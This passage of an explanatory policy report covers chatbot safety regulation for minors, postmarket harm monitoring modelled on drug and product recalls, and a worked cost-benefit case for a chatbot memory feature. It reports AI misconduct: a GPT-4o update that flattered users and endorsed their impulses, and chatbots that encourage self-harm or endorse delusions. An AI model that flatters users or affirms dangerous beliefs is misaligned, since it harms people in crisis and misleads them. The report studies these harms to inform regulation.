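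For apps, the operator must first request the age signal that another California law requires operating systems and app stores to provide. The signal places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Someone using a web browser may have no such signal, so the operator must then use the standard in the state's social media law. The proposed rules for that standard allow facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. A user's own declaration of age would not be sufficient.

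There is an odd gap between the two routes, because an operator may treat the signal as actual knowledge even though it can begin as a birth date typed while setting up a phone. Children who set up their own phones may have typed a false date. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* mentions one safeguard, that a company can't wilfully ignore clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong. A user who keeps asking for help with eighth-grade homework might provide such information.

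The proposed rules would also require any method of determining age to be reasonably effective at identifying minors and to have a measurable accuracy rate. Companies would have to publish a report on how they determine age. According to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), the state published the rules in May 2026, was still reviewing public comments, and must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027.

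Adam's Law could still produce the ban Newsom wanted to avoid. Eichen and Leong point out that an operator that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so, without the risk assessments, audits and parental controls. A small company might find it cheaper to turn teenagers away than to make its chatbot safe for them.

### New York's banned features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, which clearly includes ChatGPT. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to minors. Under the law, a chatbot must not, among other things:

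- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- flatter the user or present outputs as its own opinions
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating
- encourage secrecy or discourage the user from seeking help.

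An operator must use an approved method to establish that a user isn't a minor before providing any of these features. Until detailed rules are in force, it must offer more than one method, including at least one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires it to be kept. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that penalties could include shutting a chatbot down.

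Some of the bans target behaviour that plaintiffs blame for deaths, but others could make a chatbot less safe. Under New York's ban on lasting memory for children, if a girl mentions a severe allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe on Wednesday, the chatbot apparently can't take the allergy into account. It might also have to ignore an earlier suicide threat. California's ban has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, and New York should have included one too.

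The rule on emotional questions has a similar problem. Suppose a boy asks how many tablets are in a packet and the chatbot asks whether he is thinking of hurting himself. That question may be what he needs, but a cautious lawyer could see it as unsolicited. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

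### Bills in Congress

The strictest federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. The SAFE Bots Act, a milder House bill from late 2025, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to AI and to suggest breaks, but it would also override state laws on the same subjects.

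Neither bill had become law when New York acted, and Levy describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves, but his executive order of December 2025 told his advisers to exempt child-safety laws from their proposal to override state rules. For now, companies have to follow a growing number of different state laws. According to LaCasse, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026.

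A federal rule would spare companies from building a different product for each state, but it would also spread any mistake to the whole country. If New York's limits on chatbot memory harm teenagers, researchers can at least compare teenagers there with those in California.

### What companies have done

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still use the service to make videos and stories with its characters. The company also introduced its own age-prediction model and third-party age checks.

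OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT from age 13 with a parent's permission. In January 2026 it began predicting which accounts belong to minors, using the age people give, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active and how they use the product. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, or lacks enough information to be confident, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. An adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access through a selfie check run by an outside company.

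OpenAI gave no error rates when it launched the system. There appears to be no published evidence that OpenAI's change or Character.AI's has reduced self-harm, psychiatric emergencies or deaths. A fall in the number of teenage accounts wouldn't be enough to show this, because some teenagers would have opened adult accounts and others would have gone elsewhere.

Whether an exclusion helps could depend on where the excluded users go. If severe harm follows the pattern of the Singaporean comparison, Character.AI's decision would help a teenager who moved to ChatGPT but make little difference to one who moved to Grok.

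### Privacy and free speech

A company has to check the ages of adults as well in order to identify children. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. People who tell a chatbot about an illness or an affair have even more reason not to link a passport to their account.

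Better methods can reduce this danger. An age bracket from a phone reveals little about the user, and software can estimate age from a photograph on the device without sending the image anywhere. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supports California's proposed rules, writing that they would protect children without compromising users' privacy or constitutional rights (EPIC, 2026). Its support helps answer the claim that every age check threatens privacy. But New York's requirement to delete age data will help only if companies and their contractors obey it.

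Predicting age from behaviour avoids collecting documents from most people, but the company has to analyse how everyone uses the product. Detecting a crisis requires even more sensitive information. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that operators may have to process and keep mental health data to meet their duties under California's first chatbot act. A company that already reads messages for signs of suicidal thinking could add an age estimate with little further loss of privacy, as long as it doesn't use the estimate for advertising.

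The objection about speech is partly legal. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that law covered material states could already keep from children. Children can legally read most of what a chatbot writes. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors because the games counted as protected speech.

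Defenders of the new laws can reply that the laws regulate how a product behaves, such as pretending to be in love with a child, and leave most subjects open. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words are speech. The Florida judge who let the claims against Character.AI proceed wasn't prepared to decide at that stage that they were. New York's ban on presenting outputs as the chatbot's opinions looks harder to defend than its ban on promoting self-harm, because it also covers harmless opinions, such as one about a novel.

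### Lost benefits and worse products

Business groups argue that age rules will take useful tools away from children. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version of New York's bill, warned that students from poorer households who use AI in place of a private tutor would suffer most. The final law lets a chatbot explain algebra to a 15-year-old, so children should lose little if companies build a version for minors, but they would lose a lot if companies decided that the legal risk wasn't worth taking.

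A teenager whose parents are violent, or would throw them out for being gay, may have good reasons to ask a chatbot before asking an adult at home. Adam's Law expressly lets a chatbot give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Requiring a parent's permission for every conversation would shut out some of the children who most need that information.

The clearest evidence on whether age checks send users to other products comes from pornography sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) studied American states that had introduced age checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48 per cent. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by about 24 per cent. The study couldn't separate children from adults,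 and people may be less willing to replace a chatbot that has stored details about them than a video site. Even so, a regulator should expect some users to leave for products that ignore the rules, and should start enforcement with the most dangerous of those products.

### Matching the age check to the restriction

The harm from an error depends on what happens to a flagged user. Let a be the harm from wrongly restricting an adult and m the harm from leaving a minor unprotected. By the same rule as in the drug-approval model, a company should restrict an account when the probability that it belongs to a minor exceeds a/(a + m).

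An adult loses little from a restriction that only makes answers more careful and removes romantic role-play. If leaving a minor unrestricted does nine times as much harm as restricting an adult (m = 9a), the company should apply the restriction whenever there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the user is a minor. A restriction that closes the account could take years of work from an adult and a useful tutor from a minor. If the two harms are then equal (m = a), the company should require a probability above 50 per cent and offer an easy appeal.

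For a general-purpose chatbot, this favours keeping teenagers on a safer version and erring on the side of applying it. Sexual role-play can require a strict age check, since adults who don't want to prove their age can still use everything else. A companion app that does badly in crisis tests should exclude minors until it improves. Referrals to crisis services and more careful handling of delusions should be on for everyone, because the age check in the example misses a million minors and isn't designed to identify adults in crisis.

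## Monitoring after release, withdrawal and return

Nobody can yet say whether New York's limits on chatbot memory will prevent any severe harm, because the evidence can only come after they take effect. New products raise the same problem because trials usually miss very rare harms. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after release, which they call postmarket surveillance.

### How regulators look for harm

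Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect of a drug to the FDA through its MedWatch programme, and companies must pass on the reports they receive. Such reports can reveal a harm that nobody was looking for, but most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of reporting in 12 countries and found that a median of 94 per cent of cases went unreported. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, and their number can jump after a news story even if the drug is no more dangerous.

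The rules for medical devices are stricter. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and a hospital has 10 working days to report such a death. But someone has to suspect the device first. Patients have no duty to report, so the FDA may never hear about a device that fails at home.

The FDA can also search for harms itself through its Sentinel system, which examines insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of Americans. Sentinel can count how many people took a drug and how many of them later fell ill, whether or not anyone made a report. It misses harms that never lead to medical care, and it works best for products whose use appears in the records. A pharmacy claim shows that a patient collected a drug, but no similar record shows that someone talks to a chatbot every night.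 The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers therefore had to search clinicians' notes for mentions of chatbots.

For consumer products, a company must tell the CPSC about a possible substantial hazard within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information, according to CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*. A company that is truly uncertain may investigate first, but under LegalFix's *Section 1115.14*, the Commission will assume after 10 days that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found. This reporting process is much faster than the one for devices, but it still relies on a company to recognise that its own product may be dangerous.

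### What a chatbot system would need

Investigators would first need a case definition. The *Report on adverse event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, gives the example of a chatbot enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions, but two reviewers could easily disagree about what "enabling" means. A workable definition might require a severe harm, use of the chatbot in the previous 30 days, and a chatbot reply of a type listed in advance, such as one that encourages suicide or endorses a delusion.

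A case would be confirmed if investigators had both the transcript and a medical record or death certificate, probable if they had only one of these, and possible if they had only someone's account. Even a confirmed case wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Investigators should also keep reports in which the transcript looks harmless, because otherwise they could find only the faults already on the list.

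Anyone should be able to make a report, including relatives, teachers and therapists, and the form should ask for the product, its version and the date. Small details of the form can matter. HSJ, a British health journal, reported that the MHRA had received only five reports about AI tools that take notes during medical appointments, although doctors already used them widely. When HSJ searched the reporting website for the 23 registered suppliers, the site recognised only three. The MHRA added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them, and said people could have used a separate form.

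Researchers would also need access to conversations, which may contain very private information. Dohnány and colleagues want companies to share safety data with regulators and researchers through privacy-preserving analysis. For example, researchers could send a program to the company's secure computers and receive only totals, excluding any small enough to identify someone. An auditor would have to check that the company hadn't left out inconvenient conversations. To investigate an individual case, researchers would need the transcript itself, with permission from the user or, after a death, the family.

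The company could ask users for permission to match their accounts with hospital and death records, to connect conversations with what happened afterwards. At the world suicide rate, 3.5 million consenting users would include about 315 suicides in a year. Researchers could compare those people's conversations with those of about 1,260 users who had expressed similar distress and survived. If a fifth of the survivors had received a certain kind of faulty reply, and people who received such a reply had 1.5 times the odds of suicide, the standard formula gives the researchers about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the association.

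This study would need far fewer people than a trial with 18 million in each group, but its results would be easier to misread. Someone close to suicide may write things that draw worse replies, and people who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse.

### Three ways to count chatbot harms

Dohnány and colleagues propose a central platform, modelled on Britain's Yellow Card scheme, where users and professionals could report new kinds of harm from chatbots. According to the MHRA's *Yellow Card reporting site*, anyone can already use the scheme to report a problem with a medical device, including software and AI. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a medical device, so a report about one might fall outside the scheme.

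*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that relies on public information. An analyst asks how many harmful events occurred among a defined group in a defined period, estimates how many people or conversations could have been affected, and compares two periods. The method classes a problem as "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and as "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling.

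The researchers tried this on American conversations in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share fell from 60 to about 33 per cent, so they classed the trend as "mitigating" even though the number of harmful conversations grew. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty, the trend was "mitigating" in 58.6 per cent and "escalating" in 9.8 per cent. In the rest, it was too uncertain to classify.

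Those estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data. Mengesha and colleagues applied the company's figure of 0.15 per cent of weekly users to every chatbot and estimated the harmful share from its results on deliberately difficult test conversations. The trend they found therefore largely reflects user growth and OpenAI's test scores. The 4 million total is probably too high for ChatGPT, since most real conversations are easier than the tests, but it could be too low for a product with weaker safeguards.

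News reports would have been a poor substitute. The researchers found 77 matching entries for 2025 in one incident database, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

The California Legislature's 2025 act requires chatbot operators to report annually, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Each operator must give the number of crisis referrals and describe how it detects and responds to suicidal thoughts and how it stops the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users. It must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking.

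A high number of referrals could mean that a company has many users, many users in distress, or a sensitive detector. The number of users would help distinguish these explanations, but the act limits the report to a list of items that doesn't include it. An earlier version of the act would have required independent audits and annual reports on suicide-related interactions, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

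Adam's Law fills part of the gap for children. Under the text on GovBuddy, operators that admit children must offer the public a way to report incidents from July 2027, and the attorney general must open a separate complaint channel by January 2028. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. But the law doesn't require operators to pass the reports they receive to the state. An earlier version would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final law leaves this out.

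| System | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow cards for chatbots | New kinds of harm, described by the people who saw them | Most cases, and the number of users |
| Mengesha and colleagues' framework | Whether harm per conversation is probably rising or falling | New causes of harm, and differences between products that publish no figures |
| California's annual reports | How many crisis referrals each company issues | The number of users, and what happened after the referral |

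A regulator would do best to combine Yellow Card reports, which could reveal a new problem, with company data, which could then show how common it was. The state could also require companies to report the number of users and the results of test conversations, which would make the referral counts easier to interpret.

### Alosetron

In February 2000 the FDA approved alosetron (Lotronex), which treats irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhoea. Some patients in the trials had developed constipation or ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel gets too little blood, but the most serious complications appeared only after many more people took the drug. By 10 November that year the agency had received reports of 70 serious cases, including deaths.

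*Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000) explained that the FDA offered the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, a restricted programme that would have kept Lotronex available to severely affected patients. The company chose to withdraw it instead. Many patients wrote to the FDA to ask for it back, and CBS News reported that some said no other drug had relieved their misery.

In June 2002, the FDA announced that alosetron could return, but only for women with severe symptoms who had not responded to conventional treatment (FDA, 2002). BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002) describes this as the first time the agency had allowed a drug back after a safety withdrawal. Doctors had to enrol to prescribe it, though CBS News noted that they only had to declare themselves qualified and agree to educate patients and report side effects.

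By March 2002, more than a year after the drug was withdrawn, the number of known serious cases had risen from 70 to 197, including four deaths. Most of the additional reports must have been about earlier use, so anyone who judged the drug by the cases known at its withdrawal would have badly underestimated the harm.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed the drug's return. It argued that the new starting dose of 1 mg a day had not proved significantly better than a placebo, and that 12 per cent of the first 70 patients with colitis had been taking that dose. This was a serious objection because lowering the dose is a useful precaution only if the drug still works at that dose.

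The FDA gradually relaxed the restrictions and ended them in 2023, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. The agency's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* explains that it did so because reports of the two main harms had been stable since 2002 and a Sentinel search found that new patients developed colitis about as often as the label predicted. The stable reports alone would have been weak evidence, because fewer people were taking the drug, so the same number of cases could have meant a higher risk. The Sentinel search avoided this problem by counting patients as well as cases.

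### The Rock 'n Play

From 2009 to 2019, Fisher-Price sold the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held babies at a 30-degree angle. Doctors already advised parents to put babies to sleep flat on their backs. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, found that the company had consulted only one doctor, not a paediatrician, about the product's safety and had tested it with just 62 infants. By the rule of three, even if the test had harmed none of them, it could have ruled out only a risk above about 1 in 20.

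Australia's consumer agency raised concerns soon afterwards, in 2010, and Canada stopped Fisher-Price from marketing the product as a sleeper in 2011. The company received a report of a baby's death in December 2012. Two months later, a paediatrician wrote to the company that using the product for routine sleep was unsafe. The company replied that it met all applicable standards. A Fisher-Price engineer later led the committee that wrote the voluntary standard for inclined sleepers, which set the maximum angle at exactly 30 degrees.

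In February 2018 Fisher-Price told the CPSC that it knew of 14 deaths but denied that the product was defective. Its consultants calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. CPSC staff rejected the comparison, partly because the consultants had used sales figures to estimate how many cribs were in use, and families often hand cribs down or sell them second-hand.

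The staff were right to reject it, but a count of deaths couldn't prove that the sleeper was dangerous either. About 9 in every 10,000 American babies die suddenly and unexpectedly in their first year. If 4.7 million babies each spent a twentieth of their sleep in a Rock 'n Play (an invented share), about 210 would have died in one even if it was no more dangerous than other places to sleep. It was more informative that some of the babies had rolled onto their fronts and suffocated. The CPSC paid $248,000 for a study of how babies move in inclined sleepers. The study concluded in September 2019 that none of the products it evaluated was safe for sleep. Fisher-Price could have paid for the same study with less than 1 per cent of the product's 2017 sales.

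Parents learned little of this at the time. Federal law restricts what the CPSC can publish about a named company's product, so its May 2018 warning about inclined sleepers didn't mention the Rock 'n Play. In early 2019 the agency accidentally gave its data on the deaths to Consumer Reports. Fisher-Price recalled the product in April, within days of learning that the magazine planned to publish the data.

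At the time of the recall, the CPSC knew of just over 30 deaths. CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock ‘n Play Sleepers* (2023) put the total at about 100 by January 2023, including at least eight deaths after the recall. Most of the other added deaths had presumably happened before the recall but hadn't been reported by then, though Fisher-Price said it couldn't confirm the product or the circumstances in some cases. According to a statement in CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), sleepers remained in people's homes because the company offered weak incentives and had a complicated recall process.

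### Magnet sets

If a child swallows two strong magnets, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and tear holes in it. From 2012 the CPSC pressed companies to stop selling sets of tiny magnets, which many adults used as desk toys, and in 2014 it issued a rule that effectively banned them.

In November 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Zen Magnets v. CPSC* because it found the agency's analysis of costs and benefits inadequate. Injuries had already been falling when the agency wrote the rule, and many hospital records didn't show what kind of magnet a child had swallowed. The agency had also paid too little attention to the sets' usefulness in education and research.

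Magnet sets went back on sale. Middelberg and colleagues (2021) found that American poison centres handled 444 per cent more magnet cases a year in 2018–19 than in 2012–17. Those figures cover all kinds of magnets, so the sets may not explain the whole increase. In 2022 the CPSC issued a new rule, after estimating that emergency departments had treated about 2,400 magnet ingestions a year since 2017. The rule covers more types of product but exempts magnets sold solely for purposes such as teaching, research and industry.

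The exemption addresses one of the court's main objections, and the agency might have avoided years of delay by including it in 2014. A regulator that wants to restrict a chatbot's memory, for example, should first find out who benefits from it and whether an exception could preserve those benefits. It will also need incident reports that identify the product and version, or it will have the same trouble the CPSC had showing what caused the injuries.

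### Shock devices

In March 2020 the FDA banned devices that give people electric shocks to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others. Only one American institution, the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts, still used them, on about 50 people with intellectual or developmental disabilities. The FDA found that the shocks could cause burns, pain and psychological trauma. The centre and some residents' families argued that nothing else had worked, and challenged the ban in court.

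A federal appeals court overturned the ban in July 2021 by two votes to one. The FDA had banned the devices for this purpose but left similar devices available for other uses, such as helping people stop smoking. The court held that the law let the agency ban a device altogether but not for one use, because the FDA could not interfere with a doctor's choice of how to use a legal device. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to ban particular uses, and the FDA proposed a new ban in March 2024.

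The power to suspend a single feature or use is even more important for a chatbot, which has thousands of uses. A regulator that could only ban ChatGPT completely would probably never do so, however badly the chatbot handled one kind of conversation. Any law on chatbots should therefore give the regulator this power.

### GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. Some of the company's testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. None of its release tests checked for excessive agreement. The company later concluded that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had weakened the training that limited flattery.

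OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April and finished in about a day. Because a chatbot company can reverse an update this quickly, an unnecessary pause does much less harm than an unnecessary recall of a product like the Rock 'n Play, so the company can act on weaker evidence.

Withdrawing the whole model was much harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Alosetron had also returned because users asked for it, but only for patients with severe symptoms and few alternatives. OpenAI limited GPT-4o to people who could pay, a restriction that has nothing to do with safety.

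Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published results that GPT-4o gave undesired answers in about 60 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with about 20 per cent for GPT-5 at its launch. OpenAI published those results in October, about two months after it restored GPT-4o, so subscribers couldn't have known about them when they first asked for it back.

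In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users protested again. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but that could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI said it was retiring the model because few people used it, and did not present this as a safety withdrawal. It appears to have published nothing on how the people who lost GPT-4o fared afterwards.

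Retiring the model was probably right, since newer ones could do the same tasks and handled crises better in tests. For some users, though, their attachment to the model was the main benefit, and another model couldn't easily replace it. It may also have been harmful, but breaking it suddenly could hurt too, as participants' sadness at the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests. Two weeks' notice is short for someone who has confided in a chatbot every day for a year. OpenAI could have given those users more notice, offered them help finding human support, and asked for volunteers to take a survey a few months later.

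### Triggers to set before release

A company will find it easier to set fair limits before users are attached to its product and before withdrawal would cost it much revenue. The table lists proposed triggers for a general-purpose chatbot. The numbers are starting points, and an outside body should approve them and judge whether the company has met them.

| Decision | Trigger | What the company must do |
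|---|---|---|
| Pause an update | A safety score falls below its published minimum, or reports of possible cases reach a set alarm level | Restore the previous version within 24 hours, unless that version is less safe overall |
| Pause a feature | Three confirmed cases involve the same fault | Turn the feature off and tell the regulator within 24 hours, then investigate for up to 30 days |
| Withdraw a feature or model | After 90 days, the company can't show that a redesign or narrower restriction would make the risk acceptable | Publish the evidence, give users notice unless the danger is urgent, and help those who depend on the product |
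| Readmit it with restrictions | A corrected version passes the original tests, and an outside reviewer agrees that its likely benefits exceed its harms | Start with adults who have the most to gain and the fewest alternatives, and count both users and cases |
| End the restrictions | Two years of monitoring show no increase in severe harm per user | Keep the warnings and continue monitoring |

These pauses don't require proof that the chatbot caused a death, because transcripts of dangerous replies are reason enough to correct the replies. Users lose more from a withdrawal than from a pause, so the company gets time to look for a narrower solution. But it must produce evidence by a deadline, unlike Fisher-Price, which could keep selling the Rock 'n Play while the CPSC tried to establish whether it was dangerous.

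The alarm level has to allow for chance. Suppose a company receives an average of two reports a month of possible cases involving its chatbot. If the alarm level is six, chance alone will trigger it in about 1.7 per cent of months, which gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the level to eight would reduce that chance to about 1.3 per cent, but the company might respond later to a real problem. Six seems reasonable for pausing an update, because users lose little if they go back to last week's version for a few days. The company would need to raise the level as the number of users grew, and investigators should check whether a sudden increase in reports followed a news story.

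Pressure from users should also have limited influence on readmission. Users' letters can show that a product has benefits the company or regulator overlooked, as they did for alosetron, but they can't show that it has become safer. If users ask for a withdrawn model back, the company should find out what they miss about it and try to provide that in a safer version. It should restore the old model only if that fails and the model meets the conditions for readmission.

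## A worked decision for a chatbot feature

Suppose a company with 500 million weekly users wants to give its chatbot lasting memory and a warmer manner. People in trials like the new version, but it gives worse replies to users in crisis. The company has to decide whether to release it. All the inputs to this case are invented except the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, 0.15 per cent, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.

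The situation is realistic. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes updates that increased ChatGPT's use and made the chatbot act like a friend and confidant. OpenAI didn't see how many disturbing conversations followed. Its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

### Why the feature could do harm

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and tested them on questions with known answers. The warmer versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11.9 points more often when the user mentioned feeling sad. Two models trained on the same conversations to sound cold did about as well as before, so the researchers attributed the extra errors to the warmth.

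Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They retrained three models on ordinary conversations without changing the tone, and these models often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm versions. They mainly blame training material that doesn't match the model's tasks. Both results could be right, because at least two of their models were much smaller than those in the cold test, and retraining may damage small models more easily. When Shi and colleagues matched the material to the tasks and used warmth only for emotional support, most of the losses shrank, though one model got worse at writing code. That gives the company a reason to think a redesign could work.

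Memory can also make a chatbot too agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use what they remember about a user, reports that most models nearly always endorsed the user's stored beliefs and that turning memory off substantially reduced the failures.

### From harmful replies to deaths

At OpenAI's rate, 750,000 of the company's users show signs of suicidal planning each week. The company assumes that each has one such conversation. In its tests, the current chatbot gives a seriously harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 of these conversations, and the new version does so in 3. The feature therefore adds

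750,000 × 2/1,000 = 1,500

seriously harmful replies a week, or 78,000 a year.

Nobody knows how often such a reply leads to a death that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The company assumes a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which gives between 8 and 780 deaths a year. If people in crisis had three such conversations a week instead of one, both death estimates would triple.

One study gives some reason to doubt the top of the range. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* examines Sona, a mental health chatbot that alerts clinicians when a user may be suicidal. In the study's second phase, clinicians completed 71 risk assessments and found only one person who was having suicidal thoughts at the time. But they reached only 42 per cent of the people who had triggered alerts, and the others may have been in more danger.

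Death records wouldn't narrow the range either. At the world suicide rate, about 45,000 of the company's users would die by suicide each year anyway, so even 780 more would raise the total by only 1.7 per cent.

### Five options

The company could release the feature to everyone, add a warning, limit it to adults, switch it off when software detects distress, or delay it for three months to redesign it.

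The company assumes that the warning would lead 20 per cent of people in crisis and 5 per cent of everyone else to turn the feature off. Deaths would then fall only to between 6 and 624 a year.

If the share of minors and the age check are the same as in the earlier example of 100 million users, an adults-only limit would take the feature away from 13.5 per cent of users. If crises and benefits are equally common at every age, both fall by 13.5 per cent, so the balance between them doesn't change. The limit also does nothing for adults such as the 29-year-old in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, parents and best friend. Admitting teenagers and relying on alerts to their parents would be risky too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such alerts failing.

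Detection helps much more. The company assumes that its detector is as accurate as the one in the earlier example, catching 90 per cent of people in crisis and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. The feature would then stay on in 75,000 crisis conversations a week and add 150 harmful replies instead of 1,500. Added deaths would fall to between 1 and 78 a year. About 5 million users would wrongly lose the feature each week, and only 12 per cent of those flagged would be in crisis. These false alarms are tolerable because the users affected would only go back temporarily to the chatbot as it was last month.

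Sona's detector did better than this in a test. It caught all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. But the test was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate ran from 0.2 to 2.3 per cent, equivalent to between 1 million and 11.5 million of the company's users a week. The test also left out ambiguous conversations. Sona's detector reads a transcript after the conversation has ended, whereas the company's would have to work before the chatbot replies.

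The conversations a detector misses may be the worst ones. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's filters had usually underestimated the severity of content they wrongly let through. If the missed tenth of conversations contained 30 per cent of the added harmful replies, the feature would still cause between 2 and 234 deaths a year.

Human reviewers couldn't replace the detector, because the company would need nearly 12,000 of them working full time to spend five minutes on each flagged user. The small team that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages already can't keep up, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

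In the redesigned version, the chatbot would remember practical facts but not hopeless or delusional beliefs. It would also keep short notes on earlier signs of danger, as ChatGPT does. OpenAI rated its own notes at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. The chatbot would sound warm when someone wanted comfort and plain when it had to correct a dangerous belief. The company hopes these changes would lower the rate of harmful replies to 1.2 per 1,000. With the detector as well, the feature would add only 15 harmful replies a week.

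### What the feature is worth

Trials suggest that people like these features more than they benefit from them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. All the participants found it more useful as the days passed, but memory didn't speed this up. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had no effect on emotional or social health, and that people rated the friendlier chatbots no more helpful than the colder ones. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one additional person ended up wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.

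A serious benefit seems most likely if a chatbot prevents mistakes by remembering a medical condition for years, but neither trial tested this. The company assumes that 1 user in 10,000 gains about a week of healthy life a year in this way, which adds up to 1,000 healthy years across all users. The average gain is only a minute per user, so no trial of ordinary users could detect it. The company would have to test the feature on the people it expects to gain most, such as those taking several medicines.

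Following the decision rule set out earlier, the company doesn't count convenience or enjoyment, because people in crisis would bear a risk of death for them. It assumes that each death costs 40 healthy years. Applying the net-benefit formula to all users together, open release breaks even when the chance that a harmful reply leads to a death is

1,000/(78,000 × 40) ≈ 1 in 3,100.

If harm to the worst-off gets three times the weight (w = 3), the limit is 1 in 9,400. The table gives this limit for each option, adjusted for the benefit that option loses.

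| Option | Added deaths a year | Highest acceptable risk per harmful reply, w = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 8–780 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 9,400 |
| Warning | 6–624 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Adults only | 7–675 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 9,400 |
| Switch off when distress is detected | 1–78 | 1 in 315 | 1 in 945 |
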